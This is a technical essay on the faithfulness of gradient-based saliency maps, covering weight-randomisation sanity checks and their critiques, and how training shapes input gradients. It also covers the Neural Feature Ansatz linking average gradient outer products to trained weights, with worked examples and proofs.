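Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps for a photograph, also failed the weight test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) later confirmed that a bug in the code behind these results had kept the maps of both guided methods unchanged even when early layers were randomised. In the paper's own runs, guided backpropagation maps still did not depend on the last layer.

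The mixed result for gradient × input comes from the input. For example, an input x = (0, 1, 10) might have gradient (2, −1, 1) in the trained network and (−1, 2, −2) in a randomised one. The scores are then (0, −1, 10) and (0, 2, −20). Their absolute values rank the features in the same order, giving a rank correlation of 1, but the signed scores rank them in opposite orders, giving −1. Over many random gradients with no preferred sign, the signed correlation averages zero. On Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, although the signed correlation had fallen to zero almost immediately.

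Whether these methods fail therefore depends on whether the sign is part of the explanation. In a linear model, the sign separates evidence for the output from evidence against it, so discarding it loses a good deal of information. Multiplying by the input can also hide a feature that the network learned. In *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps*, Brocki and Chung (2020) pasted black squares on half of 4,000 photographs and trained a classifier that detected them with 99.8% accuracy. Rectified Gradients, a relative of guided backpropagation that multiplies by the input at the end, gave every pixel in the squares a score of zero. Leaving out the multiplication corrected this.

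A network's architecture also contributes structure to an attribution map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one small filter over an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. Within a uniform region, the same neighbouring positions are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges, even if the filter is random.

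### How later layers stop mattering

Guided backpropagation is one of a family of methods that modify the backward pass. Several of them, including a common variant of LRP, use what Sixt and colleagues call the z⁺ rule. This rule passes a unit's relevance down only to units that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. Each step down a layer therefore multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries and columns that each sum to 1.

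Sixt and colleagues proved that a long product of non-negative matrices tends to a matrix of rank one, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no zero column and no two perpendicular columns. A rank-one matrix turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the attribution map at the input then has the same pattern regardless of the relevance that starts at the output.

The effect is visible with three small matrices, numbered from the input upwards:

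- Z₁ has the rows (0.6, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.7).
- Z₂ has the rows (0.8, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6).
- Z₃ has the rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.8).

The columns of each product are the maps that result from placing all the relevance on one of the two units at the top.

| Product | All relevance on unit 1 | All relevance on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z₁ | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| Z₁Z₂ | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.42, 0.58) |
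| Z₁Z₂Z₃ | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.44, 0.56) |

With three layers, the maps for two different classes are almost the same. Each column of a new product is a weighted average of the previous product's columns, so the columns can only move closer together. For the same reason, the first pixel's share stays between 0.42 and 0.54 if any other matrix of this kind replaces Z₃. Cascading randomisation makes this sort of replacement, since it leaves the lower layers and their activations unchanged.

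Negative entries remove the constraint. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has perpendicular columns, and so does every power of it, so two classes never receive the same map.

To measure the collapse in real networks, Sixt and colleagues propagated pairs of random relevance vectors backward from a late layer and calculated the cosine between them at each earlier layer. On the ImageNet classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the cosine reached at least 0.99 for almost every modified rule tested. For one photograph, the LRP map for "Persian cat" was nearly identical to the one for "King Charles spaniel". The exceptions were DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that equals gradient × input. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, its maps collapsed too. This is good evidence that the missing negative values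 cause the collapse.

A recent method has a similar weakness. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) splits a network into streams with non-negative weight matrices, and its SplitLRP maps barely change when the last three layers of VGG-16 are randomized. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients in the streams. The rank-one theorem suggests another possible cause, and both could be present.

### Alignment with the input

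The theorem does not cover guided backpropagation, which keeps negative weights and instead removes negative values of the gradient. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an account of the whole family, in which the methods combine the weights of active units in a way that aligns the map with the input. One hidden layer is enough to see how this can happen. Let

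f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_jᵀx)

The input gradient is the sum of v_j w_j over the active units. Guided backpropagation replaces v_j with max(v_j, 0). A unit is active only if w_jᵀx is positive, so its weight vector has a positive component along x, and so does any sum of such vectors with positive coefficients. If the weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution and there are many units, the components in other directions cancel out and the sum points almost exactly along x. So even when the network has learned nothing, guided backpropagation returns something close to the input image. In the ordinary gradient, random coefficients v_j have both signs, so the component along x tends to cancel out too.

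The paper concludes that these maps represent the input information used in the decision, not scores for the input features. It criticises earlier theories for describing the odd behaviour without predicting any more of it, and notes that modified methods have helped to detect spurious correlations. On this reading the maps are useful, but for a much narrower purpose than their users usually intend. They show what information passed through the network, but not which parts of it counted for a cat and which for a dog.

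### Objections to the tests

A map can also stay the same for legitimate reasons. If a picture shows a single digit on an empty background, the map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may highlight it too because nothing else is there. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images it receives, so a comparison on one task mixes the network's influence on the map with that of the images.

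They therefore built tasks on which a correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one task, each picture combined a photograph from each of two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group. After training, guided backpropagation and the plain input gradient both highlighted only the espresso, whereas an untrained network's maps covered both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld obtained similar results with digits next to simple shapes.

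Their evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. It is compatible with the findings of Sixt and colleagues because the trained and random networks in these experiments can differ in every layer, including the early ones that do affect guided backpropagation.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a disagreement between two ways of ranking attribution methods. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each method ranked highest. Blurring the regions chosen by guided backpropagation and several LRP variants lowered the classifier's output more than blurring those chosen by the input gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. The weight randomisation test, however, ranks guided backpropagation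 below all three. Binder and colleagues concede that blurring creates unrealistic images, so the ranking from their blurring test isn't a perfect standard either.

Part of their explanation is that noise improves the randomisation score. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C₂ is a small constant. Unrelated patches have a covariance near zero, which makes the factor almost zero. A "method" that ignored both the image and the network and printed fresh static each time would get close to the best possible score. Input gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be nothing more than that.

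Attribution maps can also stay similar because randomisation leaves some of the network's computation in place. If the trained lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the random layers above them cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly alter the output. Binder and colleagues found clear correlations between a ResNet-34's class scores before and after they randomised single layers, so its maps should stay similar.

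Strong activations also tend to keep their influence on the output. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution to the next unit. Their theorem implies that the weaker group then has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Regions with strong activations in the last trained layer therefore continue to dominate the output, even though its value changes.

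Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to the weights. They recommend using the test only to check for any response, not to rank the methods that show one. They also suggest that randomising from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strong activations first.

### Revised tests and results from 2026

Researchers have kept the tests but changed how they measure and interpret the results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects. *Playing the network backward* (2026) dropped SSIM in response to criticism from Binder and colleagues, but still used rank correlations of absolute values, which they had also criticised.

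*qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of an image classifier with a built-in attribution map, shows how much the result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. After full randomisation, the built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between their top 10% of image patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. The map appears to fail the test by the first measure and pass it by the second. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the features in opposite orders.

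It also matters which layers are random. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a detector of crop diseases on 40 pictures of apple leaves and reported these rank correlations with the original map:

| Random layers | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| The above and the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

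The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. The last row casts doubt on this explanation. If image structure alone produced the correlation, it would survive randomising the whole network, but most of it disappears once the earlier blocks are random. The trained features in those blocks probably account for much of the similarity, as the argument about strong activations predicts.

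A correlation of 0.26 is hard to judge without knowing what two unrelated networks would produce. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) makes this comparison for a graph-based model of the Earth system. It randomises all the weights with five different seeds, then compares the random networks' maps with one another and with the trained network's map. The similarity between two random networks' maps estimates how much the input and architecture alone contribute. For Integrated Gradients, the trained network's maps resembled the random networks' maps less than the random networks' maps resembled one another. Gradient × input also did well, and the maps had almost no spatial similarity to the inputs. The failures seen on digits and photographs therefore do not necessarily occur with other kinds of data.

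### Why passing is necessary but not sufficient

If randomisation substantially changes how a network uses its input, a faithful attribution must change too. Passing the randomisation test is therefore necessary for faithfulness, as long as the tester has checked that the function really did change. It isn't sufficient, because flipping every map from a passing method left to right gives another method that passes with the same score but credits the wrong side of every photograph. The score stays the same because reordering the pixels of two maps in the same way doesn't change their rank correlation.

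Passing a randomization test also gives little information about how training produced the weights. Methods that satisfy implementation invariance, such as Integrated Gradients, respond to random weights or shuffled labels only because the network's function changes.

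## How do weight updates shape the input gradient?

Gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. The input gradient is a linear combination of those weights, so one can trace part of it to particular training examples, while the rest comes from the random initial weights.

### Adding up the updates

Suppose the first layer is dense, meaning every input feature feeds into every unit, and computes z = Wx + b. The gradient of the loss on example i with respect to W is δᵢxᵢᵀ, where δᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Each step on that example, with learning rate η, subtracts ηδᵢxᵢᵀ from W, and every row of this update is a multiple of xᵢᵀ. The same property holds for any dense layer if x stands for that layer's input, and *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) builds a training method on it.

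Without weight decay, the whole run adds up to

W = W₀ − Σᵢ aᵢxᵢᵀ

where W₀ holds the initial weights and aᵢ is the sum of ηδᵢ over all the steps that used example i. The value of δᵢ changes from step to step because the network changes, but xᵢ stays the same.

Now let s(x) = ∂f/∂z be the gradient of the chosen output, such as a logit, with respect to the first layer's sums at the input x. By the chain rule, the input gradient is Wᵀs(x). Substituting the expression for W gives

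∇_x f(x) = W₀ᵀs(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) xᵢ,  with cᵢ(x) = −aᵢᵀs(x)

The input gradient is thus an initial part, W₀ᵀs(x), plus a data part, which is a weighted sum of training inputs. This is exact for any number of layers above the first, because those layers affect only δᵢ and s(x). Predictions also split into an initial part and a data part, but that split involves the parameter gradients of every layer.

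Each training step adds a multiple of the input to each row of W, whatever the example's label. The label affects only the coefficients, through δᵢ. The coefficient cᵢ(x) is large if training on example i moved the first-layer sums in a direction to which the output at x is sensitive. In the two-layer network f(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_jᵀx), for instance, s_j(x) is v_j if unit j is active at x and 0 otherwise. Example i then contributes to the gradient at x only through units that are active at x and were active on example i at some point in training.

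Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, remark that the input gradient of a highly non-linear classifier need not contain any useful information if the training objective doesn't include that gradient. They credit gradient descent with implicitly making it informative, but don't derive how. The data part supplies a limited mechanism, because it puts training inputs into the gradient but doesn't ensure that the coefficients pick out the right ones. The data part also disappears wherever s(x) is zero. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of piecewise constant models, which people train with substitute gradients and whose true input gradient is always zero.

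### A training run by hand

The sum is easy to follow for a linear model f(x) = wᵀx, because s(x) is 1 everywhere and the input gradient is w. This example uses two training points, (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label 0. The loss is half the summed squared error, so δ is the prediction minus the label. Training starts from zero weights with a learning rate of 0.5.

| Step | Weights before | δ for (1, 0) | δ for (1, 1) | Parameter gradient | Weights after |
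|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.25) |

The coefficient of (1, 0) is 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.75, and that of (1, 1) is −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The input gradient after two steps is therefore

(0.5, −0.25) = 0.75 (1, 0) − 0.25 (1, 1)

The second feature is present only in (1, 1), so its negative entry comes entirely from that point. The first feature is present in both points, so its entry is the sum of their contributions, which have opposite signs.

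If training continues, the weights approach (1, −1), which fits both labels exactly and equals twice the first point minus the second. The two points span the plane, so any other start leads to the same weights. Starting from (0, 1), for example, the data part would approach (1, −2) instead of (1, −1), but the total would still approach (1, −1). Dividing the final function's gradient into an initial part and a data part requires a record of the initial weights, because different starts can lead to the same function.

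### Features that never vary in training

Suppose the data have a third feature that is 0 in both training points, and its weight starts at 0.3. Every update to this weight is δ multiplied by 0, so it never changes. After two steps the input gradient is (0.5, −0.25, 0.3). The third feature ranks above the second by absolute value, although the training data contain no information about it.

The gradient describes the function correctly, since setting the third feature to 1 would raise the output by 0.3. But nothing in the training data supports that response, and a different random start would have given a different number. Gradient × input gives the third feature a score of zero on inputs like the training data, and so does Integrated Gradients if the baseline also has a zero there. Both would give the feature a non-zero score if its value in the input were non-zero.

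The same thing happens in any direction orthogonal to all the training inputs, even if no single feature is constant. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) states that a linear model's weights always equal their starting value plus some combination of training inputs. The thermometer weights that started at (½, −½) ended at (1, 0) because the starting weights are orthogonal to every input, so training could not remove them and only added (½, ½).

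Weights that start at zero have no initial component orthogonal to the data, so gradient descent on a least-squares problem with more features than examples reaches the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) extends this result to mini-batches and to momentum, which reuses earlier updates, because these methods still only combine gradients. Small starting weights have nearly the same effect because a small component orthogonal to the data stays small during training (*Theory of Deep Learning III*, 2018).

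Weight decay removes the leftover slowly. The loss doesn't update the third weight, so only the decay changes it. With a penalty of ½λ‖θ‖², which is half the one defined earlier, the weight is 0.3(1 − ηλ)^T after T steps. If η = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, it falls to 0.18 after 100 steps and to 0.002 after 1,000. Old contributions to the data part fade at the same rate, but new updates replace them until the two effects balance at the end of training.

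*Solving Inverse Problems with Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar result for networks with many layers and no activation functions. The whole network's response to inputs orthogonal to the data also shrinks geometrically, up to a constant. The factor is 1 − ηλ/m in the paper's scaling, where m is the number of input features. The paper's bound on the time needed to make this response negligible grows with the logarithm of the hidden layers' width.

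### A theorem for two-layer ReLU networks

In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) worked out how large the leftover is in a non-linear network with m hidden units and d input features. They assumed that all the data lie in a linear subspace, with ℓ directions orthogonal to it. The first layer starts with random Gaussian weights of variance 1/d and learns by gradient descent. The output weights are fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random.

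Let x₀ be any point in the data's subspace, and let k be the number of hidden units active there after training. With probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), the part of the input gradient orthogonal to the subspace has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

The proof relies on the fact that training never changes the orthogonal parts of the weights. These parts also don't affect which units are active at x₀, because x₀ has no orthogonal component. The orthogonal part of the gradient is therefore a sum of k independent random vectors that still have their initial values. Each vector has ℓ entries of variance 1/(md), so the squared length of the sum is about kℓ/(md), and the theorem's lower bound is half of that.

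For an input with 784 features, such as a small picture of a digit, with data confined to 32 dimensions and half the hidden units active, the lower bound is 0.49 and a matching upper bound is 0.98. Neither bound depends on the labels, the number of examples or the duration of training. If pixel values are around 1, the input's length is about 28. Near the boundary between the classes, where the output is small, a change that is small relative to the image could therefore reverse the decision.

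A large gradient alone doesn't guarantee this, because a ReLU network's slope can change near the input. Melamed and colleagues therefore proved in a second theorem that such a perturbation exists. They built it from the orthogonal parts of the initial weights, and its direction is the same for every input. But the theorem requires far more orthogonal directions than hidden units, about 65,700 for a network with 100 hidden units and 100,000 features. They describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique.

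Both remedies from the linear model, smaller initial weights and weight decay, also work here. The leftover gradient is proportional to the standard deviation of the initial weights, so dividing the initial weights by ten divides it by ten. Over T steps, weight decay multiplies the upper bound by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. Bringing the bound down to 1/√d, which is 0.036 in the digit example, takes about 33,000 steps if η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001.

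Melamed and colleagues trained all the layers in their experiments, usually from standard starting weights. With seven points on a line in the plane, an ordinary network's decision boundary passed close to the points on either side of the line. Smaller starting weights or weight decay moved the boundary away from the points. A five-layer network behaved the same way.

A more informative experiment used handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. The researchers trained several three-layer networks, dividing the first layer's initial weights by a larger factor each time, and measured how far 200 inputs had to move before the predicted class changed. Smaller initial weights increased this distance for movements orthogonal to the subspace but had almost no effect on it for movements within the subspace. The decomposition predicts this result if the data determine the network's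 behaviour inside the subspace and the initial weights determine it outside.

### Convolutions and Adam

Most image classifiers begin with a convolution, which slides small filters over the whole image. Each training update adds a weighted sum of image patches from all positions to each filter. The input gradient is a sum of these filters placed at different positions, so the part that comes from training data consists of shifted patches from training images.

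Weight sharing also lets training change the input gradient in most of the directions that a dense layer would leave unchanged. Suppose a filter (a, b) slides over three pixels and the network adds up the results, (ax₁ + bx₂) + (ax₂ + bx₃). The input gradient is (a, a + b, b). Even if the third pixel is always 0 in training, its entry b changes, because b also multiplies the second pixel. Patterns elsewhere in the images can therefore change the gradient at a corner that is black in every training image. A 3×3 filter has only nine weights per colour channel, and ordinary image patches usually vary in all nine directions.

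Adam, a widely used optimiser, changes the data part in another way. It divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as the others. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified version called sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Since the sign of δxᵀ is sign(δ)sign(x)ᵀ, each step on a single example adds a multiple of sign(x), rather than of x, to the weights.

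When a linear model starts from zero and trains on the single example x = (2, 0.1) with label 1, gradient descent approaches the weights (0.50, 0.02), which are a multiple of x. Sign descent with shrinking steps approaches (0.48, 0.48). Both solutions predict the label exactly, but after sign descent the faint feature has as large an input gradient as the strong one. A feature that is always 0 still keeps its initial weight under sign descent, because sign(0) is 0. But sign descent can change the weights along other directions orthogonal to the data. For example, (0.48, 0.48) has a component along (0.1, −2), which is orthogonal to x. *Dissecting Adam* (2017) derives similar weights for a class of linear problems with many examples, where sign descent moves along the sign of the label-weighted sum of inputs.

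The difference can persist to the end of training. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that when a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent tends towards the separating weights with the smallest Euclidean norm, while Adam tends towards those whose largest entry is smallest. Keeping the largest entry small favours spreading the weight evenly over many features. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that on some structured data, Adam with one example per step reaches the same solution as gradient descent, but Adam with the full batch does not. So the kind of input gradient that training produces can depend on the batch size as well as the optimiser.

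### Which part of a saliency map comes from the data?

When a network has a dense first layer and is trained with plain gradient descent, the part of a saliency map outside the span of the training inputs comes from the initial weights. Training affects this part only through s(x), which determines how the initial weights are combined. Within the span, both the initial weights and the training data contribute to the map, and the data can correct the initial weights.

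In practice this correction may be incomplete. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 features. The photographs also vary somewhat in the other directions, so training does correct the weights there, but slowly. In a linear model with squared error, an error in the weight of a feature of size ε changes the output in proportion to ε, and the weight's update multiplies that change by ε again. Correcting the weight of a feature a hundred times smaller than the rest therefore takes about ten thousand times as many steps.

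The data part can also contain off-manifold directions. Suppose that the data lie on a circle around the origin. At each point, the direction towards or away from the centre leads off the circle. Each training input, as a vector from the origin, points in that direction, and gradient descent adds multiples of the inputs to the weights. The inputs also span the whole plane, so no direction keeps its initial weight. Melamed and colleagues leave open what happens on curved manifolds in general.

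Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, trained a network on artificial digits that lay exactly on a curved 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels. They projected each input gradient onto the directions that stay on the manifold and divided the length of the projection by the length of the whole gradient. For a random vector, this ratio would be about 0.1. The network's ratio started at this level, rose quickly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, ending at 0.31. About 90% of the final gradient's squared length was therefore still in directions that leave the manifold.

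The start and the early rise fit the decomposition, since random initial weights are independent of the data and the first updates add training images to them. Bordt and colleagues also concluded from a run with random labels that a network learns some properties of the manifold independently of the labels, as one would expect if labels affect only the coefficients. The later fall needs another explanation. If the unchanging remainder of the initial weights were the only off-manifold part, its share of the gradient would grow only if the part along the manifold shrank. However, they trained a convolutional network with Adam, so updates could also add off-manifold components.

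They also proved that a classifier with perfect accuracy can still have off-manifold gradients. In a specially constructed problem, a classifier with no test errors and the largest possible margin has a gradient along the manifold for nearly half the inputs and orthogonal to it for nearly half. The solution that training tends to find has these off-manifold gradients, so smaller starting weights would not remove them.

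The off-manifold part visibly affects attribution maps. Bordt and colleagues split attributions into the two components and asked people which looked more structured. Participants chose the component along the manifold in 580 of 600 trials and never chose the other. Gradient × input scored 0.40 on the same digits, compared with 0.31 for the plain gradient. One likely reason is that multiplying by the input removes the gradient at black pixels, where much of the noise can lie.

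Anyone who has kept the initial weights can separate the two sources by computing one map from W₀ᵀs(x) and another from (W − W₀)ᵀs(x). This needs no training data and works with any optimiser, although the second map is a combination of training inputs only under the conditions above. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) made the same subtraction in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* before comparing trained weights with average gradients, because the initial weights would otherwise have obscured the match. In a fine-tuned network, W₀ contains the pretrained weights, so the first map may reflect the earlier training data as well as the original random initialisation.

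## Do a trained network's average gradients reveal the features it learned?

An input gradient describes one prediction and can be very noisy. Averaging gradients over many examples might show more clearly which features a network has learned to use. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that each layer's trained weights match such an average. If so, much of what people later calculate to explain the network is already stored in its weights by gradient descent.

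### Averaging without cancelling

A plain average of input gradients can be zero even if the output depends strongly on a feature. The function f(x) = x², for instance, has slope 2 at x = 1 and −2 at x = −1. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) avoids this cancellation by multiplying each gradient by its own transpose before averaging:

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

With d input features, the AGOP is a d × d matrix. Its k-th diagonal entry is the mean squared slope in feature k, which is 4 in the example. An off-diagonal entry is positive if the slopes in two features tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. For a network with several outputs, the AGOP is the sum of the matrices for each output.

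The matrix also gives the sensitivity in directions that combine several features. If z is a vector of length 1, the slope at xᵢ in direction z is zᵀ∇f(xᵢ), and so

zᵀ AGOP z = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵀ∇f(xᵢ))²

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a symmetric matrix such as the AGOP, the unit vector that makes the left side largest is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) concludes that the leading eigenvectors are the directions in which changes to the data affect the output most, on average over the data.

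Since the AGOP consists of input gradients, it depends only on the function and the data, and it satisfies implementation invariance.

### The Neural Feature Ansatz

The corresponding matrix for the weights is WᵀW. A layer turns a vector z into Wz, whose squared length is zᵀWᵀWz, so WᵀW describes how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. The k-th diagonal entry of WᵀW is the sum of the squared weights attached to feature k.

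The Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA) is the conjecture that, after training, WᵀW is proportional to the AGOP raised to some positive power. Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally used a power of 1, and later work often uses ½. Because the AGOP is symmetric, raising it to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. In deeper layers, the gradients are taken with respect to the layer's own input.

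Some relation between the two matrices is unavoidable. The input gradient is Wᵀs(x), where s(x) is the gradient with respect to the first layer's sums, and therefore

AGOP = WᵀQW,  with Q = (1/n) Σᵢ s(xᵢ)s(xᵢ)ᵀ

If Q is a multiple of the identity matrix, the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW for any W. One of the proofs by Radhakrishnan and colleagues relies on this. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that all layers above the first are random and very wide. Products of independent random weights then average to zero, so the off-diagonal entries of Q disappear. The result holds for any first-layer weights, including untrained ones, so it cannot show that training makes the AGOP proportional to WᵀW.

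Another of their proofs does involve training, but only of the first layer, starting from zero and using a single example x. Every row of W is then a multiple of xᵀ at every step. The input gradient is a combination of those rows, so both matrices are multiples of xxᵀ. This argument fails with more examples, because the gradients at different examples no longer point in the same direction. In *Feature Learning as Alignment*, Beaglehole et al. (2024) attribute the match in non-linear networks to an alignment that gradient descent produces, and they derive how it develops early in training from simple statistics of the inputs and labels. They also introduce an optimisation rule that strengthens the alignment and makes the two matrices match much more closely.

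The main evidence for the NFA is empirical. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained fully connected networks and measured the correlation between the AGOP and WᵀW:

| Task | Layers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 121 classification tasks on tabular data | Each of five | Median above 0.85 |
| Four attributes of faces, such as smiling | First | 0.970 to 0.998 |
| Rosy cheeks | Second to fifth | Above 0.78 |
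| Photographs joined to handwritten digits | First | 0.85 |

On the tabular tasks, the trained weights correlated more strongly with the AGOP than with the initial weights. The correlation with the AGOP was also higher in narrower networks and in networks that started closer to zero, where the weights change more relative to their starting values. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) extends the conjecture to convolutional filters by averaging gradients over image patches, and reports high correlations in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on ImageNet. According to Tansley and colleagues, a later version of the original work added recurrent networks and transformers.

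Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the AGOP to find features that a network should not depend on. They trained a classifier to detect lipstick in photographs of faces, with 90.8% accuracy on new photographs. The largest diagonal entries of the AGOP were for pixels around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test photograph with those of one person lowered the accuracy by 3.7%, whereas replacing the region around the eyes lowered it by 27.2%. This test, which did not use gradients, confirmed that the network relied on the region around the eyes, as the AGOP had indicated.

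### Learning features without training a network

Any differentiable model has an AGOP, including models that have no layers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to give kernel machines a way of learning features. A kernel machine predicts from the similarity K between a new input and each training example:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Solving a system of linear equations gives the coefficients αᵢ. The similarity measure is normally fixed in advance, so an irrelevant feature affects it as much as a relevant one. The recursive feature machine changes the measure by repeating three steps, which Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, set out as follows:

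1. Fit the kernel machine to the training data.
2. Calculate its AGOP on the same data.
3. Transform the inputs with a power of the AGOP, and fit again.

If the mean squared slopes in two features are 1 and 0.01, they form the diagonal of a matrix whose off-diagonal entries are zero in this example. Raising that matrix to the power ½ gives a matrix M with diagonal entries 1 and 0.1. The distance between two inputs x and z becomes √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). Two inputs that differ by 1 in only the second feature are then about 0.32 apart, so that feature has less influence on the next fit.

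On the 121 tabular tasks, this method averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. It took 40 minutes, while the networks took five hours. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the leading eigenvector of its matrix had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of a network's first-layer WᵀW.

Mallinar and colleagues applied the method to modular arithmetic tasks, such as finding the remainder when the sum of two numbers is divided by 61. Neural networks often learn these tasks by grokking, meaning that they fit the training examples perfectly long before they get new ones right. The recursive feature machine did the same. Its training loss was zero at every iteration, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight iterations before rising sharply to 100%. While test accuracy was still near zero,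 the AGOP gradually developed a striped pattern. The weights of neural networks trained on the same task had similar stripes.

These results show that average input gradients can be enough to learn useful features without parameter gradients. They do not show that networks learn in the same way, and the two methods sometimes perform differently. *K-Inverse-RFM* (Pasternak, 2025) found that recursive feature machines did significantly worse than networks on arithmetic tasks with wrong labels, unbalanced data or complicated encodings of the numbers. Transforming the training labels closed much of the gap.

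### A proof for linear networks

One can prove the NFA for a network without activation functions, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₁x. The network computes a linear function, but its training is still non-linear because the layers multiply one another. Its derivative with respect to the input is J = W_L ⋯ W₁ everywhere, so the AGOP is JᵀJ.

The proof requires adjacent layers to be balanced, which means that

W_l W_lᵀ = W_{l+1}ᵀ W_{l+1}

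Gradient flow preserves this condition. The loss depends on two adjacent layers only through their product W_{l+1}W_l. Let P be the derivative of the loss with respect to that product. The chain rule then gives

dW_l/dt = −W_{l+1}ᵀP  and  dW_{l+1}/dt = −PW_lᵀ

Differentiating the left side of the balance condition gives −W_{l+1}ᵀPW_lᵀ − W_lPᵀW_{l+1}, and differentiating the right side gives the same matrix. The difference between the two sides therefore never changes, so if the condition holds at the start, it continues to hold.

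Balance allows one to simplify the AGOP from the middle outwards. Written in full, it is

W₁ᵀ ⋯ W_{L−1}ᵀ (W_LᵀW_L) W_{L−1} ⋯ W₁

Replacing W_LᵀW_L by W_{L−1}W_{L−1}ᵀ turns the middle of the expression into (W_{L−1}ᵀW_{L−1})². The same replacement one layer down gives (W_{L−2}ᵀW_{L−2})³, and the process ends with (W₁ᵀW₁)^L. Taking the L-th root gives the theorem of Tansley and colleagues:

W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

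The relation holds throughout training. The correct power depends on the network's depth. For example, if each of L layers multiplies its input by a number w, the slope is w^L and the AGOP is w^(2L), so recovering w² requires taking the L-th root.

Standard random starting weights are not balanced, and without weight decay they stay unbalanced. Unbalanced weights can violate the NFA. For example, suppose a two-layer linear network has diagonal weight matrices, W₁ with entries 2 and 1 and W₂ with entries ½ and 1. The network returns its input unchanged, so its AGOP and every power of it equal the identity matrix. But W₁ᵀW₁ has diagonal entries 4 and 1, so it is not proportional to the identity. If both layers were identity matrices, the network would compute the same function and satisfy the NFA exactly.

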